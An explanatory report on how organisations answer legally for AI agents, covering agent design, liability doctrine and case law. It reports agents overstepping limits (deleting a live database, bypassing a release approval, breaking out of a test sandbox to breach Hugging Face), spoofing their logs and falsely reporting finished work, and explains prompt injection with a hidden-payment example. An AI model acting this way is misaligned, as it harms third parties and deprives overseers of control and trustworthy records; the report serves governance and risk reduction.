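# Accountability for AI agents: whether liability is enough, and how organisations can reduce the risk from agents they deploy

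## What an AI agent is, and what it means to hold an organisation accountable for one

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans several steps towards a goal someone has given it and uses tools to carry them out. While a chatbot drafts a reply and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can send the reply, correct the customer's record and pay out money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeat that figure in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* but warn that such surveys are prone to hype.

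An organisation that gives an agent its credentials also gives it the means to do damage. The dispute about responsibility mostly concerns cases where an agent does something nobody at the organisation asked for. Somebody then has to explain what happened, and somebody has to bear the loss. It is an open question whether the prospect of bearing that loss makes organisations careful enough beforehand.

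The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview by CNIL, the French data protection authority, an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten. Staufer and colleagues used a practical test instead. To enter their index of 30 products, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose among its tools and handle loosely worded instructions. A fixed script that issues a refund whenever a form is complete would fail that test. It also raises few of the problems discussed below, because its programmers specified everything it does.

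### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent. The central part is a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to generate more. The shop writes instructions for it in ordinary English, covering the returns policy, the tone to take and when to pass a case to an employee. Memory holds earlier conversations or company documents. Tools connect the model to other systems, here an order database, an email account and a payment service. Each tool has permissions that determine, for example, whether the agent can only read a record or also change it. The shop can add controls and a log of what the agent does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,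 Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

A request runs through these parts in a loop. For example, a customer emails a shop to say that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The scaffolding gives the model the email, the shop's instructions and anything relevant from memory. The model generates a plan, then a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its input, here an order lookup. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then generates the next step, perhaps a £40 refund, which ordinary code passes to the payment service. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

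The model only produces text, and the code and permissions behind the tools determine what effect that text can have. The shop could write "never refund more than £100" into the model's instructions, or it could set a £100 ceiling in the payment tool. The model can fail to follow the instruction, but the payment tool will reject a £101 refund whatever the model generates. IMDA therefore advises companies to prefer the ceiling to the instruction.

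### Action-space and autonomy

Talk of "powerful" agents tends to run together two properties that IMDA keeps apart. An agent's action-space is everything it is able to do with the tools and permissions it holds. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a human approving them. (Words such as "decide" are shorthand for computation here, as Staufer and colleagues say of their own usage, and imply nothing about intentions.)

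The shop can increase either one without the other. It could let the agent investigate complaints however it likes, with read-only access to orders and no payment tool. The agent might then reach poor conclusions, but it could not pay anyone. Or the shop could connect the payment service and make the agent follow a fixed procedure, with an employee confirming each refund. IMDA describes degrees of human involvement, from reviewing every action, to approving significant steps or only critical ones, to just observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. An approval checkpoint is a point in the task where the agent must wait for a human decision.

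Roughly, an agent's action-space determines how bad a mistake can be, and its autonomy how likely one is. IMDA counts access to outside systems as a factor in both severity and likelihood, since an agent that reads the open web has more ways to cause harm and also meets more material that could mislead it. For some products, the action-space is hard to define. A "computer-use" agent operates a screen and browser by clicking and typing, so it can do more or less what a person could do at the same machine, and nobody has listed everything that includes.

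### Who stands behind an agent

The shop probably built very little of its refund agent. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper, sets out what each party supplies and how much it controls. The paper comes from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including academics, officials, private lawyers and people from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The table applies the paper's scheme to the shop and merges some of its finer divisions.

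| Actor | In the refund example | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the language model | Training, safety tests, built-in safeguards; access to the model, if customers reach it through the developer's own service | The shop's instructions and how people use the model |
| Tool provider | The payment service | How the tool works, its security, who may call it and how often | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
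| Vendor | The firm that sells the finished refund agent | Choice of tools, standing instructions, order of steps, features for approval and monitoring | How the shop relies on the agent; the quality of the shop's data |
| Deployer | The shop | Whether to use an agent for refunds at all; its permissions; human oversight; monitoring | Design flaws in a bought product; outages at suppliers |
| User | The support employee who works with the agent | Requests, approvals, checks on the results | The design of the system |
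| Affected third party | A customer whose address the agent sends to a stranger | Very little before the harm; a complaint or claim after it | Everything the others chose |

One organisation can fill several rows. A shop that builds its own agent is vendor and deployer at once.

The developer can change how the model behaves but does not know that a particular shop will use it to send out money, while the shop knows its customers and its returns policy but cannot retrain the model. The shop also can't easily find out about the product it has bought. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 products has 240 entries on safety, and they found no public information for 135 of them. Only four of the products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The index is based on public documents and correspondence with the companies,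 as of the end of 2025, so a large customer may well learn more under contract, though a small shop probably won't.

The deployer therefore answers for a system whose internal workings it mostly cannot inspect. But it decides whether to use an agent for the task, and it has a large say in what the agent can access. Those two choices determine much of what can go wrong, which is the main reason to start with the deployer when asking who should be accountable.

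### Why an agent can surprise its owner without being broken

When a conventional program misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a bug in the code, but an agent can do harm even when every component works as designed. Identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random, the surrounding text differs or outside systems have changed, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Passing a test is therefore evidence that an agent will behave well later, but it does not guarantee it.

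An agent can behave unexpectedly because the model misreads its instructions. If the shop writes "keep customers happy", meaning that the agent should be polite, the model may plan to refund every customer who complains. The model can also invent a fact or call the right tool with the wrong input, and over a long task an early mistake carries into later steps. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads an agent to order far too much or too little.

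In other cases, the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts. A refund agent whose owner scores it on how many tickets it closes might close them unanswered. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to news reports of a real case, in which a gym-booking assistant had taken another customer off a waiting list.

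In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read as part of its work, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, the refund agent might open a complaint that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send £90 to a different account. The attack works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the attacker's together as text, with nothing that reliably separates them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of such attacks on the web, explains that they are more serious for agents, because hidden text that could only bias a chatbot's answer can make an agent take an action or expose confidential data. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the hostile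 content. The attacker is a human wrongdoer, but the victim may never find them, and the shop's own agent made the payment.

Agents can also cause problems when they interact with other agents. IMDA gives a hypothetical example in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents do their jobs, but the customer's complaint remains unresolved. Pricing agents at rival firms might also drift towards the same high price without any instruction to collude. Testing each agent alone would reveal neither problem. Bengio and colleagues add that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, which is a concern because the market relies on few model families. They also caution that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited, so this concern is based more on reasoning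 than on documented cases.

A deployer can therefore be fairly sure that its agent will at some point do something unplanned, but have little idea what. This matters legally because liability for carelessness is limited to foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated. Members of IMDA's working group disagreed on whether a general expectation of surprises is enough to make a particular harm foreseeable.

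### Accountability, liability and what would be "enough"

An agent is not a legal person and has no assets, so people and organisations have to answer for what it does. Accountability is the duty to explain the agent's conduct, correct it and bear its consequences, both inside the organisation and towards outsiders. Liability is the part of that duty that the law enforces, mainly by making someone pay for harm.

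If a shop's refund agent emails one customer's address to another, an accountable shop works out from its logs what happened, withdraws the permission that made it possible, tells the customer, and finds out which manager approved that permission and why. It may also owe money. Liability covers only the money, and in practice often only if the customer brings a claim. A shop that changes nothing after its insurer pays has met its liability but done very little else that accountability requires. Explaining the agent's action is also difficult, because the reasoning a model writes out before it acts may not be a faithful record of what produced the action, as IMDA's working group noted when it discussed proof.

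Two kinds of liability recur in the debate. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless.

Both operate after the event. Damages can shift a loss to somebody else once the money has gone, but they cannot undo the disclosure of an address emailed to a stranger. Controls can prevent the loss itself, as when a £100 limit in the payment tool stops the £900 refund, but they never remove all risk. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and IMDA's framework leaves the organisation to judge whether it is tolerable. This is awkward when somebody outside the organisation would suffer the loss, because that person has no say in the judgement. Liability is one way to make the organisation take their loss into account.

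IMDA's working group broadly agreed that the purposes of liability are to compensate victims, deter harmful conduct and place responsibility on those who took on an obligation or were at fault. It weighed these purposes against the wish not to stifle useful technology. Whether liability is "enough" depends on which purpose is being considered.

Liability would be enough to compensate injured people if it returned them as close as money can to their position before the injury, and if claims were quick and inexpensive enough to be worth bringing. That requires a defendant who can pay and a way to prove the case.

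Deterrence works if organisations take the precautions that are worth taking, even if some harm still happens. It weakens when victims are poorly compensated, unless reputation or regulation makes up the difference. Suppose an approval checkpoint costs the shop £5,000 a year and removes a 2% yearly chance that its agent does £1 million of damage to other people. The shop should have the checkpoint, because it prevents an expected £20,000 of harm a year. But if only one victim in ten recovers compensation, the shop expects to pay out only £2,000 a year, and on a narrow view of its own interest it will skip the checkpoint.

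Whoever had control and misused or neglected it should be held responsible and bear the cost. The working group worried that whoever had the least bargaining power would bear it instead, because each company in the chain would disclaim the risk and pass it down to the next.

A rule can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. If the shop had to pay for every harm its agent caused, victims would have less to prove and might be paid sooner. Some members of the group objected that such a rule treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not. That seems only half right, because the company that tested would still pay less often if the testing worked.

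## Recorded cases of agents doing what nobody authorised

Which rule works best depends partly on how agents go wrong in practice, and the public record is short. A few cases from 2026 include enough detail to examine what task somebody set, what the agent could reach, what it did, how anyone noticed, what harm resulted and who answered for it. In some of them, a company was using an agent for everyday work, while in others a developer was training or testing its own models and had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards.

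### In everyday business use

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

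Nobody had knowingly given the agent the means to do this. It found an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to log in, in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours so that somebody could undo it. The agent instead sent its request through Railway's programming interface, which carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation.

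The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane wrote that it did not. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that it did, including tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token led people towards the broadest kind. On either account, PocketOS did not know what the token could do and had left it where the agent could read it.

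Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the database was already gone. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The lasting harm was therefore disruption and a great deal of work. Crane's first post, written before the recovery, describes three months of reservations as gone, so anyone who relies on it alone will overstate the loss.

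After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it generated a list of the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of its own actions may not reflect what led to them. It is better evidence of the agent's instructions, since Crane confirmed that the rules listed were consistent with Cursor's documented rules and his own. The rule quoted most fully in the list forbids destructive commands to git, the system that tracks versions of the code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover deleting a storage volume, though a human colleague would probably have understood its purpose. A longer list of forbidden commands would have had other gaps, and Crane concluded that the limits have to be built into the tokens and the interface, where an agent cannot ignore them.

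PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all played a part in the incident. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, deferred the question of the model's role, and said he had contacted lawyers. Railway made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours and promised to review how it presents its tokens. But the car rental firms had no dealings with most of these companies. They had paid PocketOS, which spent its Saturday reconstructing their bookings.

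A second business case is only an anecdote that somebody told IMDA's working group. In it, an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, but the head of engineering, who had to authorise any release to the live system, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval requirement and released the fix. The group's paper doesn't name the company, give a date or mention any damage, and the fix may have been perfectly good.

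The working group took the story as a sign that guardrails may not fully solve the problem, but it could equally show that the company had no real guardrail. The anecdote has too little detail to tell which. If the agent's own permissions allowed it to release code, the approval step was only a convention among colleagues, like the shop's written instruction never to refund more than £100. The agent may instead have got past a proper technical barrier, which would be more worrying.

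### In OpenAI's own tests

The largest recorded case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block such work. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and were each supposed to work alone. However, they shared one service, an internal store from which they could install software.

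Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in the software store and started leaving messages there. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, which roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were using (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

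Agents then got through the software store to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, using login details that its users had left publicly exposed. About 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one small component to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

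The two reports explain the agents' aim differently. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR, whose investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI tools, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If so, hundreds of agents broke into another company to get round a safeguard that did not exist. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that as a risk beforehand.

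The break-in itself was easier to foresee. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity took the software store offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

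Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that the attackers were probably its own agents until 20 July, after a new alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

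OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents harmed outsiders: Hugging Face, users whose exposed logins they exploited, and a customer of a cloud-computing company, whose application they took over and used as a relay. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents they were. Once it knew, its chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion to its agents, stopped the tests and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

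OpenAI also let METR in, which is more than most companies have done, but this was a limited check. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR wrote openly that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. So there are two accounts of what the agents did, but the story of the ignored alerts comes mainly from the company that ignored them. (It is not a flattering story, which counts in its favour.)

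Agents' logs may also be unreliable evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained "spoofed" entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples it found were small trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings seem to conflict, though they may concern different logs. A deployer that expects to explain an agent's conduct from its logs needs to keep those logs where the agent cannot alter them.

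Another case involving OpenAI concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the reported dates, one of the company's agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI was aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the agent gained access. OpenAI therefore knew at least ten days before the government did. The dates don't show what task the agent was doing or whether it saw anyone's records, so the case offers little evidence about prevention, but it does show how long an affected organisation can go without the information it needs to protect people.

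### How far the laboratory lessons carry over

A shop with a refund agent is in a very different position from OpenAI in July, so the Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to how office software will behave. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. It was given hacking tasks, could work on them for unusually long, and ran with its filters off. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. That figure is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI itself built after the attack, but a large difference of this kind is plausible.

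On 8 May, during training, one of OpenAI's agents was given the ordinary office task of completing a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it could not open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent tried to break through the software store to get at the files.

PocketOS's agent also met an obstacle, a credential that did not match, and the obstacle for the agent in IMDA's anecdote was an absent manager. Each agent kept going by a route that nobody had meant to leave open, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS or the shared service at OpenAI. A deployer can search for forgotten tokens and shared services in advance without knowing what an agent might do with them.

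The lesson from the June alert at OpenAI also applies elsewhere. The monitoring system raised an alert and people traced the cause correctly, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since expanded a system that scans agents' written reasoning, and it claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made those changes after studying this attack, so the claim is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Even with an alert, somebody would still have had to be willing to stop the tests.

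Responsibility was easier to assign in the OpenAI case because OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents. Once it had identified them, there was no chain of suppliers to argue over. The PocketOS case is much closer to what most deployers would face.

### A staged study

For *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server where other people could talk to it. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

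In the study, Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and fell into loops that consumed resources. Some accepted an impostor as their owner, and unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a job when the state of the machine showed it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. The researchers also describe failed attempts to make agents misbehave, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

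They rate these agents as able to do small tasks alone but unable to recognise reliably when a task is beyond them and they should hand it back. The cases of the spreadsheet and the mismatched credential fit this rating fairly well.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and they are right. A manager who assumes that no agent would take orders from a stranger now has a reason to check. But the study's eleven cases cannot show how often such failures would happen in a business. Twenty people were trying to cause trouble, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful company would grant. Scheduled tasks also often failed to start, and a human prompted most of what the agents did.

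The study has better records than most incidents. The researchers kept full chat logs and had no customers to reassure, whereas the main accounts of the PocketOS incident come from two companies that were blaming each other. But no member of the public lost anything in the experiment, so nobody had to compensate a victim or decide which supplier was at fault.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

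These cases don't show how often agents do unauthorised things, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. Suppose twenty companies each report a deleted database in a year. The rate would be one in a hundred if companies gave agents 2,000 comparable tasks that year, but one in a million if they gave them 20 million.

The number of failures is also uncertain. The PocketOS case became public because the company's founder was angry and posted about it. He might not have done so if Railway had restored the data within an hour. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, drew on press reports for its *PocketOS* entry, so its coverage of cases like this depends on what journalists choose to report. A refund agent that overpays every fiftieth customer by £5 will not make the news, even though it might cost a large retailer more over a year than a spectacular mistake would.

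Even the Hugging Face figures, which include a total, don't give a useful rate. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, which is a few per cent, but these agents were reading one another's messages. METR found that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. That makes the episode closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures. Another company's agents might also have no message board to find.

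A single case can still help a deployer judge whether a particular control would have made a difference. The answers in the table are judgements about what would have happened with a control in place. They are most certain for PocketOS, where the chain of events was short.

| Case | Narrower access | Approval | Monitoring | Slower rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (business use) | Would have prevented it: a token for web domains only could not delete a database | Would have prevented it if Railway's system had enforced it; written rules did not | Little help against a nine-second deletion | Would have helped if the agent had started on a machine with no live credentials |
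| Approval workaround (business use, anecdote) | Would probably have prevented it if the agent's account could not release code | Already required, but the agent got round it | Could have prompted a quick reversal | Would have helped if the agent could at first only propose fixes |
| Hugging Face (laboratory test) | Would have closed the routes the agents used, though they might have found others | Impractical for every step; a firmer decision before the restart on 7 July could have prevented it | Could have prevented it, had staff stopped the tests after the June alert | Smaller batches would probably have limited the scale and left time to review |
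| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent, task unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Could have shortened the delay before OpenAI knew | Unknown |
| *Agents of Chaos* (staged study) | Would have limited the destructive commands and the partial takeover | Could have stopped disclosures to strangers, if the real owner had to confirm them | Could have caught the loops and the false reports of finished work | The study resembles the trial a company could run before launch |

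## How the law ties an agent's act to an organisation

The car rental firms that lost their bookings in April could complain to PocketOS or sue a company, but they could not sue the agent that deleted the database. A defendant needs legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and owe duties. People, companies and governments have it, but AI agents do not, as IMDA's working group notes.

Legislators could give AI agents legal personality, as they did for companies long ago. Maritime courts in many countries also let a creditor sue a ship, seize it and have it sold. Those arrangements work because the claimant has something to collect. An agent is a running program that owns nothing, and anyone with the right access can copy or delete it in seconds. A judgment against it would go unpaid and would let the deployer blame the agent. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested making the most sophisticated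 robots "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed such a law.

A claimant therefore has to show that the agent's act counts as the act of a person or an organisation, which lawyers call attribution. Attribution alone does not establish liability. For example, an email that a shop's agent sends may count as the shop's email, but the shop may still owe nothing if it took reasonable care. Claimants can try to show attribution in several ways, all of which lawyers developed for simpler programs or for human beings.

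### The agent as an instrument

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of American agency law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, academics and practising lawyers. In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be such an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and if one malfunctions, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction.

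The claimant has to show who was using the program and that the program did the act. If a shop's refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer can use the shop's account and logs as evidence. The shop cannot defend itself by replying that the software sent the message.

However, the customer whose address the agent disclosed still needs a legal rule that makes the shop pay for the disclosure. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail without warning has still driven into the car in front, but in many places owes nothing unless carelessness contributed.

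It can also be hard to say who the user is. Of the four companies involved in the deletion at PocketOS, PocketOS is the most natural "user", since the agent was doing PocketOS's work on PocketOS's account. The answer is less obvious when a consumer operates a shopping assistant through a vendor's servers, and two large companies have spent a year in court over that question.

### Contracts that no human reads

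Suppose the shop's agent orders 500 kettles from a wholesaler's website at three in the morning. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms.

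The wholesaler has to show that both sides had agreed to deal electronically, which it can usually do from how they behaved. It also has to show that the order was the shop's act, which it can prove in any way, for example by showing that the order came through a login only the shop had. The deal must also meet the ordinary requirements for a contract.

The drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions. They also foresaw software that would act autonomously, and their official comments leave courts free to take this into account when interpreting the definition. But they gave little help to a business whose own program makes an error. An individual who types 100 instead of 10 on a company's website can sometimes cancel, provided the site offered no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly. A shop whose agent orders 500 kettles instead of 50 mostly has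 to rely on the general law of mistake.

Contract also does not help outsiders, because ordinarily only the parties can enforce an agreement, as IMDA explains. The car rental firms therefore could not rely on any promise that Cursor or Railway had made to PocketOS.

### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to apply when the other side is a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used the one its programmer had set for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system then forced two other customers to buy at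 that price to cover their debts. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 had been watching. The court reasoned that a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. The court therefore examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that anyone who accepted his fallback price would be acting under a mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit that. The majority found that he had not, and B2C2 won on this point. He had chosen the price as a precaution for when the program lacked data.

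Lord Mance dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach works only if a programmer made the relevant choice. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent finds kettles on a supplier's website at 40p instead of £40 and orders a thousand. If an employee had written a rule to buy whenever the price fell by 99%, a court could ask her why. With a model-based agent, nobody wrote that rule. The developer trained a model on text, a vendor added instructions about purchasing, and the shop's manager wrote "look for bargains". None of them considered a mispriced kettle, and the agent might not place the same order if somebody ran it again.

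The agent's log might contain a sentence such as "this looks like a pricing error, so order before they fix it". That seems like knowledge, and a court could attribute it to the shop even though no employee had thought it. Or the court could look for knowledge only among the humans, find none and let the shop keep the kettles, which would give companies a reason not to monitor their agents. Lord Mance's test suits agents better because it doesn't depend on anybody's actual thoughts. The trial judge in *Quoine* had limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left open how to treat artificial intelligence.

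### What an agent tells a customer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The reply was that he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "remarkable". The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything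 on it.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

The Air Canada ruling is probably the most useful one for a shop with a customer service agent to know, although small-claims rulings do not bind other courts. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle, the shop should expect to honour that. But a customer who spent an hour coaxing the agent into offering the kettle for a penny would find it hard to show that she reasonably relied on the offer. A customer would also have to show carelessness, which could be difficult if the company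 could prove that it had tested its system thoroughly. The ruling offers little guidance on such a case, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

The reasoning also fits statements better than actions. Statements on a company's website are plainly the company's own, but it is less clear how the reasoning applies when an agent acts in somebody else's system.

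### The employee analogy

An employer normally has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a wrong, and did so within the scope of the job. Treating AI agents the same way has some appeal, because they do work that employees used to do, under the organisation's direction and for its benefit, and the victim would not have to prove that a manager had been careless.

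Applied literally, the rule does not cover software, because software cannot be an employee or owe anyone a duty of care. A court willing to extend it to AI agents would have to ask whether the same conduct by a human would have been wrongful. A court could answer that question in some cases. For example, most people would consider a human engineer careless for doing what PocketOS's agent did.

The scope of the job is harder to adapt to AI agents because it depends on what the employee was trying to do. Under the Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who speeds to finish the round is within scope, but one who stops to rob a bank is not. PocketOS's agent was clearly working on its assigned task. But suppose a prompt injection leads the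 refund agent to send £90 to an attacker. The shop is responsible if the agent resembles a clerk deceived by a fraudster, but may not be if it resembles a clerk who has begun working for the fraudster. The deceived clerk seems the closer match, since the model treated the attacker's text as the shop's.

Roman law denied slaves legal personality, so it needed rules for attributing the contracts they made. If a slave made a contract on the master's orders, the other party could claim the full amount from the master. If the slave was trading with a fund that the master had set aside, the claim was limited to the value of the fund. Some modern writers see this as a possible model for AI agents, with the deployer's liability depending on how much it had authorised. A cap would suit a purchasing agent with a fixed budget, but it would do little for somebody whose address the agent had disclosed,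 because that harm is unrelated to the size of any fund.

### When the vendor is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns an older kind of automated decision, but it bears on who besides the deployer may be liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He says one rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

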